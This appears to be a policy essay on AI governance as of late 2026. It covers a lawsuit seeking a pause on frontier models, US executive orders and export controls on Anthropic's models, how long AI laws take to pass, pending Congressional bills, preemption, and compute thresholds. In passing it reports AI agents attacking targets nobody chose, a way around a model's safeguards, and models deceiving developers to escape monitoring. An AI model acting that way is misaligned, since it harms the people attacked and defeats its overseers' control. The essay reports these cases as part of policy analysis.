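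On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. If they won, the court would impose a pause under existing law.

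That law is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The claim against recursive self-improvement would apply the law to research inside a lab, though people usually invoke it against misleading advertisements and hidden fees.

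The plaintiffs face several obstacles. To show that a practice is "unlawful" under this statute, they must normally point to another law that it breaks, and no statute plainly forbids using AI to improve AI. They could argue instead that the practice is "unfair", a vaguer standard that gives a judge more freedom but also more reason to hesitate. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. The state's supreme court made this easier for organizations in 2023 by accepting that staff time spent responding to a threat can count as a loss, but the nonprofits would still have to prove such a loss.

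California judges may also refuse to decide complicated questions of economic policy that they think belong to a legislature. Whether to stop five of the world's leading AI companies is a very clear example. A judge who issued such an order would have to define which models it covered and find a way to check that the companies obeyed.

A preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is under way, could avoid years of waiting for a trial. To get one, the plaintiffs would have to show that they are likely to win and that continuing development in the meantime would do more harm than stopping it. The executives' warnings would help show the harm, but the plaintiffs would still lack a rule against the research. The suit therefore seems unlikely to produce a pause soon, though it may force the companies to answer in court for things their leaders have said in essays and interviews.

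### Biden's reporting rule and how it ended

A president can act faster than a court or a legislature. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of their safety tests. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring these reports.

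Biden's executive order on AI was a rare use of an old law to cover the training of models before they became products. It gave the government information but no power to stop a dangerous training run. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lasting regulation that would have required regular reports, but it did not finish it before Biden left office. Donald Trump revoked the order without a vote in Congress on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months.

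### The 2026 review of models before release

About sixteen months later, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order of his own. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, in April. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft of the order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The presidential order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to build a classified test of AI's hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order's section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing or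 approval. The order rests on the president's general authority and names no statute that would let the government demand a model, so on paper a company can refuse.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework within the order's 60-day limit. They did not publish it, and it was still secret on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) examined what outsiders did not know about it. Fortune (2026) reports that officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and that they asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. The review therefore comes at the end of development, so a lab could use a model for its own research for months before the government saw it, and would never have to submit a model it did not plan to release.

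### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could also compel a company to act. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could access them, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government let some American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

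The legal basis was export control law, which limits what American companies may send abroad. An "is informed" letter lets the Commerce Department impose a license requirement on one company immediately, without public comment. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agencies formally reviewed the June order, and that the official in charge said they didn't have to.

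Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in the world.

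The biggest legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the user receives only answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software from abroad was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's likely reply, that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. It argues that this reply is weak, because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempts ordinary compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes work out the original code from it.

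The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is less critical of the government and calls its authority "plausible". Export law covers information needed to make or use controlled items, and an AI's answers might qualify if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought the department lacked that power. The critics seem to have the stronger case about ordinary users.

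The department would have a stronger legal case for controlling the weights themselves. This control could affect research by keeping foreign employees away from the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. American employees could still continue the same research and use the model to help with it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. An order can therefore achieve its purpose before a court decides whether it was legal. This helps in a real emergency but is dangerous if officials are mistaken or vindictive.

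### Whether a company could refuse

David Sacks says the administration first asked Anthropic to close a way around Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic says Amazon researchers had found a narrow trick that exposed minor software flaws, which several weaker models could also find. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments, the two that tested Fable before its release, had let the launch go ahead. The voluntary review evidently gave Anthropic little protection.

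OpenAI was more accommodating, limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of export controls makes the review "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion in June. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

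A company that resists may also lose business elsewhere in government. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a California judge called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

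A company may legally decline the review, but doing so is risky because the government can respond with an order that takes effect the same day, and the company may lose weeks of sales before a judge rules on it. This gives officials real power over releases, though that power depends heavily on who holds office and whom they distrust. A fast executive order also helps only if it is still in force when the danger comes. Biden's reporting rule took months to set up and ended with his presidency, while the controls on Fable took three days to impose and lasted 18 days.

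### Whether existing law is enough

Some opponents of new AI laws argue that governments should enforce existing laws instead. Dickinson makes this case for the general law of contracts, fraud and injury, and Rinehart treats existing powers as a reason not to hurry. The same reasoning can count against a pause, since there is less need to stop research if courts and regulators can already deal with the harm it causes. The argument is strong for everyday harms. Privacy authorities, attorneys general and injured families can act now, and a new statute might only repeat duties that companies already have.

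Governments can act early when they have an emergency power and are willing to interpret it broadly. The Garante acted after a fairly minor breach, and the Commerce Department withdrew Fable without showing that anyone had used it to do damage. The common objection that existing law applies only after harm is true of most damages claims, but not of existing law in general.

A better objection is that these powers do not match the danger. None of them clearly lets an American official require a lab to test a model before using it internally, or delay its use in building the next one. Trump's June order directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but hacking laws usually require intent, so they are hard to apply to agents that attack targets nobody chose, as OpenAI's did in July. The one recent attempt to apply existing law directly to automated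 research is the nonprofits' suit, which seeks a pause.

Emergency powers also make a poor permanent system. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls for a statutory agency to review AI security, with emergency powers designed for the purpose and safeguards against industry capture. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), also says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair statutory process.

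A government should try its existing powers before waiting for new ones when AI products harm the public. But existing powers do little to speed up enforcement against automated AI research inside a lab, because legislators still have to pass a law that makes the dangerous conduct illegal.

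## How long it takes to pass a new AI law and bring it into force

In the seven-stage example, passing a law and waiting for its duties to apply took 24 of the 54 months. Real AI laws have taken from four months to more than seven years to go from a first draft to the day an authority can act on a breach. The last column of the table gives this time to the nearest month. Dates after December 2026 are scheduled and could still change.

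| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Duties apply | Enforcement powers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | Apr 2023 | Jul 2023 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2023 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | 22 |
| US Take It Down Act, duties on platforms | Jun 2024 | May 2025 | May 2025 | May 2026 | May 2026 | 23 |
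| Colorado's AI Act | Apr 2024 | May 2024, replaced May 2026 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | Jan 2027 | 33 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2025 | Aug 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2024 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, AI inside regulated products | Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2028 | Aug 2028 | 87 |
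| California's SB 1047 | Feb 2024 | Governor vetoed it, Sep 2024 | Never | Never | Never | None |

Laws that are passed and take effect quickly tend to require less. SB 53 puts disclosure duties on a handful of large developers, while the EU's AI Act also covers thousands of businesses that use AI to hire, lend or teach. The measured time also depends on when the count starts. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 as a short statement of intent, and its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, added the main duties in July, less than six months before they applied. But Wiener had already spent most of 2024 on a stronger bill, SB 1047. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months to bring a law into force.

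Even minor, largely uncontroversial federal measures on AI can take more than a year to become law. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied 684 federal documents on AI and gave three examples of the time between proposal and enactment. A provision on research fellowships at the National Weather Service took 664 days (about 22 months), a program to teach government buyers about AI took 445 (about 15 months), and changes to the systems used against human trafficking took 435 (about 14 months). The researchers chose these cases to illustrate delay, so they are not averages, and a minor bill can be slow because nobody is in a hurry to pass it. However, the examples leave out bills that never pass, which are the majority.

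The Take It Down Act shows how long an AI law can take even when Congress broadly supports it. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, but it took 11 months to become law, and platforms then had another year to prepare.

### Bargaining and vetoes

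The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each had to settle a position before negotiating with the other. ChatGPT appeared 19 months into this process. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) points out that the original proposal dealt with systems built for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Negotiators therefore had to write rules for the most important models while the talks were already under way. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for those models. France and Germany both had start-ups that hoped to compete with American companies. The negotiators reached a deal that December. Legal editing, translation and the final votes took until May 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

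The delay did some good. If the EU had passed its law in 18 months, it would have finished just before ChatGPT came out, and the law would have had no rules for the models that now cause most concern. Legislators would then have had to pass an amendment to add them.

A veto delayed California's AI law. SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write safety plans and be able to shut the model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that the bill singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. The veto led to a weaker law whose main duties started in January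 2026, 12 months later than SB 1047's would have.

A governor can get a similar result without using the veto. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and its duties were to start 90 days after signature. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to sign it, and did so only after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite also moved the start to January 2027. If Hochul had signed the original in June, it would have applied by the autumn of 2025, more than a year earlier.

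### When the start date moves

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, five weeks after it was introduced. Two and a half years later, no company has had to obey it. The Act was meant to prevent discrimination by AI that companies use to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Polis signed with reservations and urged legislators to improve the Act before companies had to comply in February 2026. They could not agree on how, so in August 2025 they moved the date to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department sided with xAI. In May the legislature replaced the Act with a narrower law that mainly requires companies to tell people when AI has shaped a decision about them. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027.

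A waiting period helps companies prepare, but it also gives opponents another chance to fight the law, just when compliance costs are closest and the legislators who wrote it may have left office or turned to other issues. The two laws in the table with the longest waits, Colorado's and the high-risk part of the EU's, were both delayed by about a year or more. SB 53, with a three-month wait, and China's measures, with a one-month wait, took effect on time. Four cases prove little, especially since laws that burden many businesses tend to have both longer waits and more opponents. Still, an estimate of enforcement lag should treat a start date two years away as the earliest likely date.

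### The EU's postponement

The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. They were due to apply a year later for AI inside products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Most companies planned to comply by following technical standards, but the European bodies writing those standards had fallen badly behind. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman replied that "there is no stop the clock", but in November the Commission proposed delaying the duties.

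Under the proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates but dropped the link to the Commission's confirmation. Companies now know when they must comply, but the duties cannot start early even if the standards are ready early. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*), six days before the first duties would have applied.

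The best argument for the delay was that the duties were not ready to enforce. Without standards for managing risks and testing data, each company would have had to guess what the law required or pay consultants who would also be guessing. Several member states had not yet appointed enforcement authorities. A confused start would have hurt small companies most, since they had the least money to do the work twice. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wanted to go further and pause this stage of the law until its drawbacks were better understood.

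More than 100 civil society groups opposed the Omnibus package as a rollback of digital rights. The EU's data protection authorities accepted that the timetable had become difficult, but they worried about the effect on people's rights and asked legislators to keep the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The postponement also exempts more systems, because the Act largely excludes high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. A hiring tool launched in 2027, for example, can now stay outside the rules for years.

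The delay was probably unavoidable by the time the Commission proposed it, because nobody could have finished the standards in the eight months that remained. The EU had made its mistake earlier, by letting the law's usefulness depend on standards it did not control. The delay also sets an awkward precedent, because industry experts do much of the work on technical standards, and their employers have now seen that finishing the standards late can postpone legal duties.

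The postponement of the Act did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office oversees. Its speed is more relevant to frontier risks. The postponement took 8 months, compared with 39 for the Act itself, partly because a delay is much simpler to write than a new law and partly because everyone faced a fixed deadline.

The same bill also shows that a new prohibition can take effect quickly when it is added to legislation already in progress. Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of large numbers of real women and of children. Parliament added a ban on AI "nudification" apps to the Omnibus, and the ban began to apply on December 2, about 11 months after the scandal and far sooner than a separate law would have.

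### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, though it has come closer this year than ever. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23 they introduced its core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay published soon afterwards, rightly described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress.

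By September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 10, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Six days later, Everett and Gold judged that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

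Companies also drafted bills. In October Politico published one that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Hashim also feared that passing a weak bill would use up the political opportunity to pass a stronger one. The danger is real, because Congress rarely returns to a subject quickly. Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked for the government to have the power to block risky training, so the company's lobbying has not always matched its essays.

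Three serious bills are now under consideration. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have the most advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Latest step | Draft text, December 2 | Introduced December 3 | Revised in November |
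| Who tests models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Condition for release | Meet federal safety standards | Get federal approval | No binding federal standards |
| Direct limits on automated AI research | Yes | No | No |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider SAFE the strongest. Government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release, closing the gap in existing powers. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to outsiders. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. No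 earlier federal bill directly addressed the danger of such research.

MONITOR would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model, which would give the Trump administration's informal control over releases a legal basis. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most freedom. Its original version, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), addressed risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

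All three bills will lapse if this Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. The SAFE Act's sponsors are still collecting comments on their text, and Schiff introduced MONITOR with a month left. The sponsors of all three will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, which should help with hearings and committee votes, but President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Obernolte has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

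SAFE's timetable adds to the delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months. If the sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2027 and it moved as fast as the Take It Down Act, it would become law in December 2027, and most of the measures other than the emergency power would take effect in June 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. On that forecast, even the emergency power would come slightly late, and the limits on automated research, if they are among the measures that wait, would come about two years late. If a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028, as Jack Clark forecasts, the emergency power would be in force by then but most of the bill would not.

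The early power is also weaker than it looks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but the Secretary has to know about the danger to use it. Unless the evaluators also start early, the government would depend for the first 18 months on whatever the companies chose to show it.

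The sponsors could shorten some of the waits without weakening the bill. The longest waits make sense for duties that need detailed standards, but placing a few government evaluators in a few companies needs much less preparation. Anthropic let in outside evaluators within weeks of deciding to.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Under the US Constitution, Congress can pass laws that override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Preemption has been the hardest part of the American debate over AI law. In 2025 the House passed a bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

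Proposals to override state AI laws came back in narrower forms. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act in July had a narrower override. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Jacobs calls the SAFE Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and by December none of the three main bills would displace stronger state laws.

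Supporters of an override have a decent case. A company trains one model for the whole country, so fifty sets of rules would mean repeated paperwork and perhaps contradictory duties. Rep. Obernolte's office quoted Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, as favoring uniform national standards over a patchwork of state ones. Supporters can also object on democratic grounds to California setting AI policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote there. A federal agency can also see classified information about hacking or weapons that a state regulator can't.

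The usual reply is that Congress might replace strong state laws with a weak federal one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made this argument in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, also signed by Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the June draft contained the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its sweeping override of state laws would make the draft do more harm than good as written.

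*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the June draft did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident, which makes it broader than the laws in California and New York. But the draft left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws include. Overriding the state laws on those terms would have removed a duty to report one of the clearest warning signs that a model is escaping control.

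Timing is a stronger reason for caution about overriding state AI laws than either side usually suggests. State laws are the only American statutes on frontier AI that will be in force by early 2027. If Congress canceled them as soon as it passed its own law, and federal duties began 18 months later, the country would have fewer binding rules in the meantime than it has now. It would also lose pending state bills such as California's SB 27. A three-year override passed in 2027 would last until 2030, well past most of the dates that forecasters worry about.

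Congress could avoid the gap by having any override of state AI laws take effect on the same day as the federal duties. That would keep most of the benefit of a single national standard and give companies that want one a reason to help get the federal rules ready sooner.

### Laws passed in a hurry

Legislatures can act within weeks after a shock. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, passed the Senate 98 to 1 and became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. One section let the FBI demand "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. Congress had set this power, like many others in the Act, to expire in 2005, but kept renewing it. From 2006 the National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had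 never allowed the program. Congress voted to end it that June, nearly 14 years after the Act became law.

Australia passed a law even faster after a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on March 15, 2019, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Twenty days later, the Australian parliament made it a crime for online platforms to fail to remove such videos "expeditiously". The government introduced the bill one day and parliament passed it the next, with no committee inquiry. The law did not define "expeditiously", so platforms could not tell whether they had an hour or a day to remove a video before risking a fine of up to 10% of their annual turnover.

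Enforcement of both laws began quickly because existing police and prosecutors could do it. Enforcing a law on frontier AI would require people who can test models, and few governments have many of them. Emergency lawmaking also depends on a shock that frightens legislators enough to unite them but leaves time to respond. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 frightened many people in Washington, but five months later Congress has introduced bills without passing any into law.

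A law that passes quickly may still go unenforced. In 2024 Congress took only 50 days to pass a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's American business. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the sale deadline of January 19, 2025. The law applied from that date, but on January 20 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that order until a sale went through a year later.

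### Whether China's speed carries over

China's internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and final rules in July, which took effect on August 15. A company must pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that might influence opinion. This seems to show that law can keep up with AI if a government is serious about it.

However, it is unfair to compare China's measures with the EU's 63 months, because they are agency rules made under statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information that the legislature had already passed. The State Council's legislative plan included a comprehensive AI law in 2023 but no longer did by 2025. The generative AI measures were also unusually quick. China's rules on deepfakes and on labeling AI-generated content each took about a year from draft to effect, roughly the same as SB 53.

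The measures are also narrow. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and development that does not reach the public, so a similar rule would not have restricted automated research inside a lab. Even an authoritarian government apparently thought it worthwhile to spend three months on consultation, and the regulator softened the draft after companies and academics complained. The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which nobody training on a large part of the internet can do. The final text requires them only to take steps to improve its accuracy.

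Some of what made China fast would work in a country with an independent legislature and courts. China's regulator already had the legal power, the staff and contact with the companies it was regulating. Washington moved even faster when it had those things, imposing export controls on Anthropic's models in three days. The rest would not carry over, because it depends on Chinese companies having little hope of getting a court to strike down a rule, and on there being no opposition party that can delay a bill or reopen it before it applies. Removing those checks elsewhere would save months, but the phone records case suggests how long a mistake can last when few people can challenge it.

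A democracy can have rules in four months if its legislature has already given an agency the power to write them. The United States does not yet have such a law for frontier AI.

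## How to write a rule that still fits when it takes effect

A law can take effect before a danger arrives and still fail to cover it, because legislators describe the technology they know at the time. On November 25, 2022, China's internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis", its name for AI that generates text, images, sound or video. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, describes the rules as obsolete almost at once. The term never caught on, the public had new worries, and the regulator wrote a second set of rules within a year.

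The Chinese rules did better than that account suggests, because their definition included question-and-answer dialogue and so covered chatbots when they took effect in January 2023. But the regulator still had to add fuller duties that summer, on matters such as training data. A law's definitions can therefore still fit when its duties no longer do, so drafters have to think about both.

### Precise rules and broad principles

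The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a precise rule, such as a speed limit, takes more work to write than a broad principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, because the legislature must decide in advance what the law requires. A principle is harder to apply, because companies, regulators and courts must work out what it means in each case. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

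That seems to favor principles for frontier AI, since only a few companies build the models and the models keep changing. But courts work out what a principle means by deciding cases, and when a danger is rare and severe, the first case may come only after a disaster. Precise rules are also quicker to enforce. Anyone can check whether a company reported an incident within 15 days, as California's SB 53 requires, but showing that its precautions were unreasonable takes experts and probably a long trial.

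SB 53 leaves much of the detail to large developers, each of which must write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify* because the companies have most of the technical expertise and the state needs evidence before it can write better rules. But a company can limit its obligations by promising little. More than a year after the governor signed the law, *Trust but Verify* still lists among California's unresolved choices how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. SB 53 arrived in only 12 months partly because its drafters left such questions for later.

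### When the details come late

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on details that someone else has to supply. They require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, for example, and leave two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to define that in technical standards. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply unless someone proves otherwise.

The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act's final text existed, and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The committees, which work by consensus, missed that date. By autumn 2025 they hoped to finish near the end of 2026, months after the duties were due to start. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the duties.

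Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU postponed its excessive demands on high-risk systems but left them in place. Whether or not the demands are excessive, the delay did nothing to prevent another missed deadline. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when the standards bodies are late, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement instead. Using common specifications as a stopgap would have had drawbacks too, because companies might have had to comply with one text in 2026 and another a year later.

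A better draft would have said what applies if the standards are late. For instance, it could have required companies to start testing their systems and keeping the results on the original date, and to meet the detailed requirements later. This would have protected people less than the full rules but more than a postponement, and nobody could have delayed the whole law by finishing a standard late.

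### Whether to name the technology

Legislators often try to make a law last by keeping its wording general. A law against fraud, for example, needs no amendment when swindlers start using chatbots. Dickinson prefers general law to AI statutes and wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general".

General wording works less well when the law must act before anyone suffers harm. A duty to test dangerous models needs criteria for identifying them, and the obvious criteria are technical. Even a general definition of AI may not last. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries whose definition many governments have borrowed, revised it in November 2023. The law professor Thibault Schrepel, in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, warns that a definition that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027.

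### Regulating the use, the model or the company

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk, mainly by what people would use them for. This made sense for software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. But a large language model can screen applicants, write poems and find flaws in software, so its maker has no single use to declare.

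The Council and Parliament therefore added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act now regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The risk-based rules still make sense for hiring and lending, so Schrepel goes too far in writing that the approach "collapsed". But negotiators had to add a second system of regulation to a half-finished law, and they would have had to do so even if the listed uses had been better defined.

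Rules about how AI is used go out of date slowly because people will still apply for jobs and loans in ten years. They also spare companies whose models aren't used for anything risky. But they usually start to apply too late to cover automated AI research, which a lab can do without selling anything.

Rules about models can apply earlier, even during training, although how far the AI Act covers models still being tested is a separate question. It is hard to choose which models to regulate because a lab makes many versions of each one, and a swarm of agents may together do what no single model could.

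Rules about companies avoid some of this by covering everything a company does, including experiments and the use of unreleased models. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating frontier developers this way, because the risks come from a company's whole research effort, not just its finished models. Such a law works well while only a handful of rich companies have the dangerous technology, but it works badly if a small company can build it too.

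### What a compute threshold measures

Legislators who regulate models have usually chosen them by how much computation went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a typical language model, a rough estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters to improve it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 calculations (FLOP).

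Compute became popular with legislators because it has usually risen along with capability and is fairly easy to count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is detectable, that suppliers can withhold it, and that few companies make the chips. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, while capability tests have to wait until there is a model. The same paper warns that companies do not always disclose, or even track, the exact compute they use.

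The two best-known thresholds differ in more than the number.

| | EU AI Act, Article 51 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The line | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" |
| What counts | The "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" | The original training, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
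| A model above the line | The Act presumes "high impact capabilities", but the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk | It is a "frontier model" |
| A model below the line | The Commission can still designate it | It is not a frontier model, whatever it can do |
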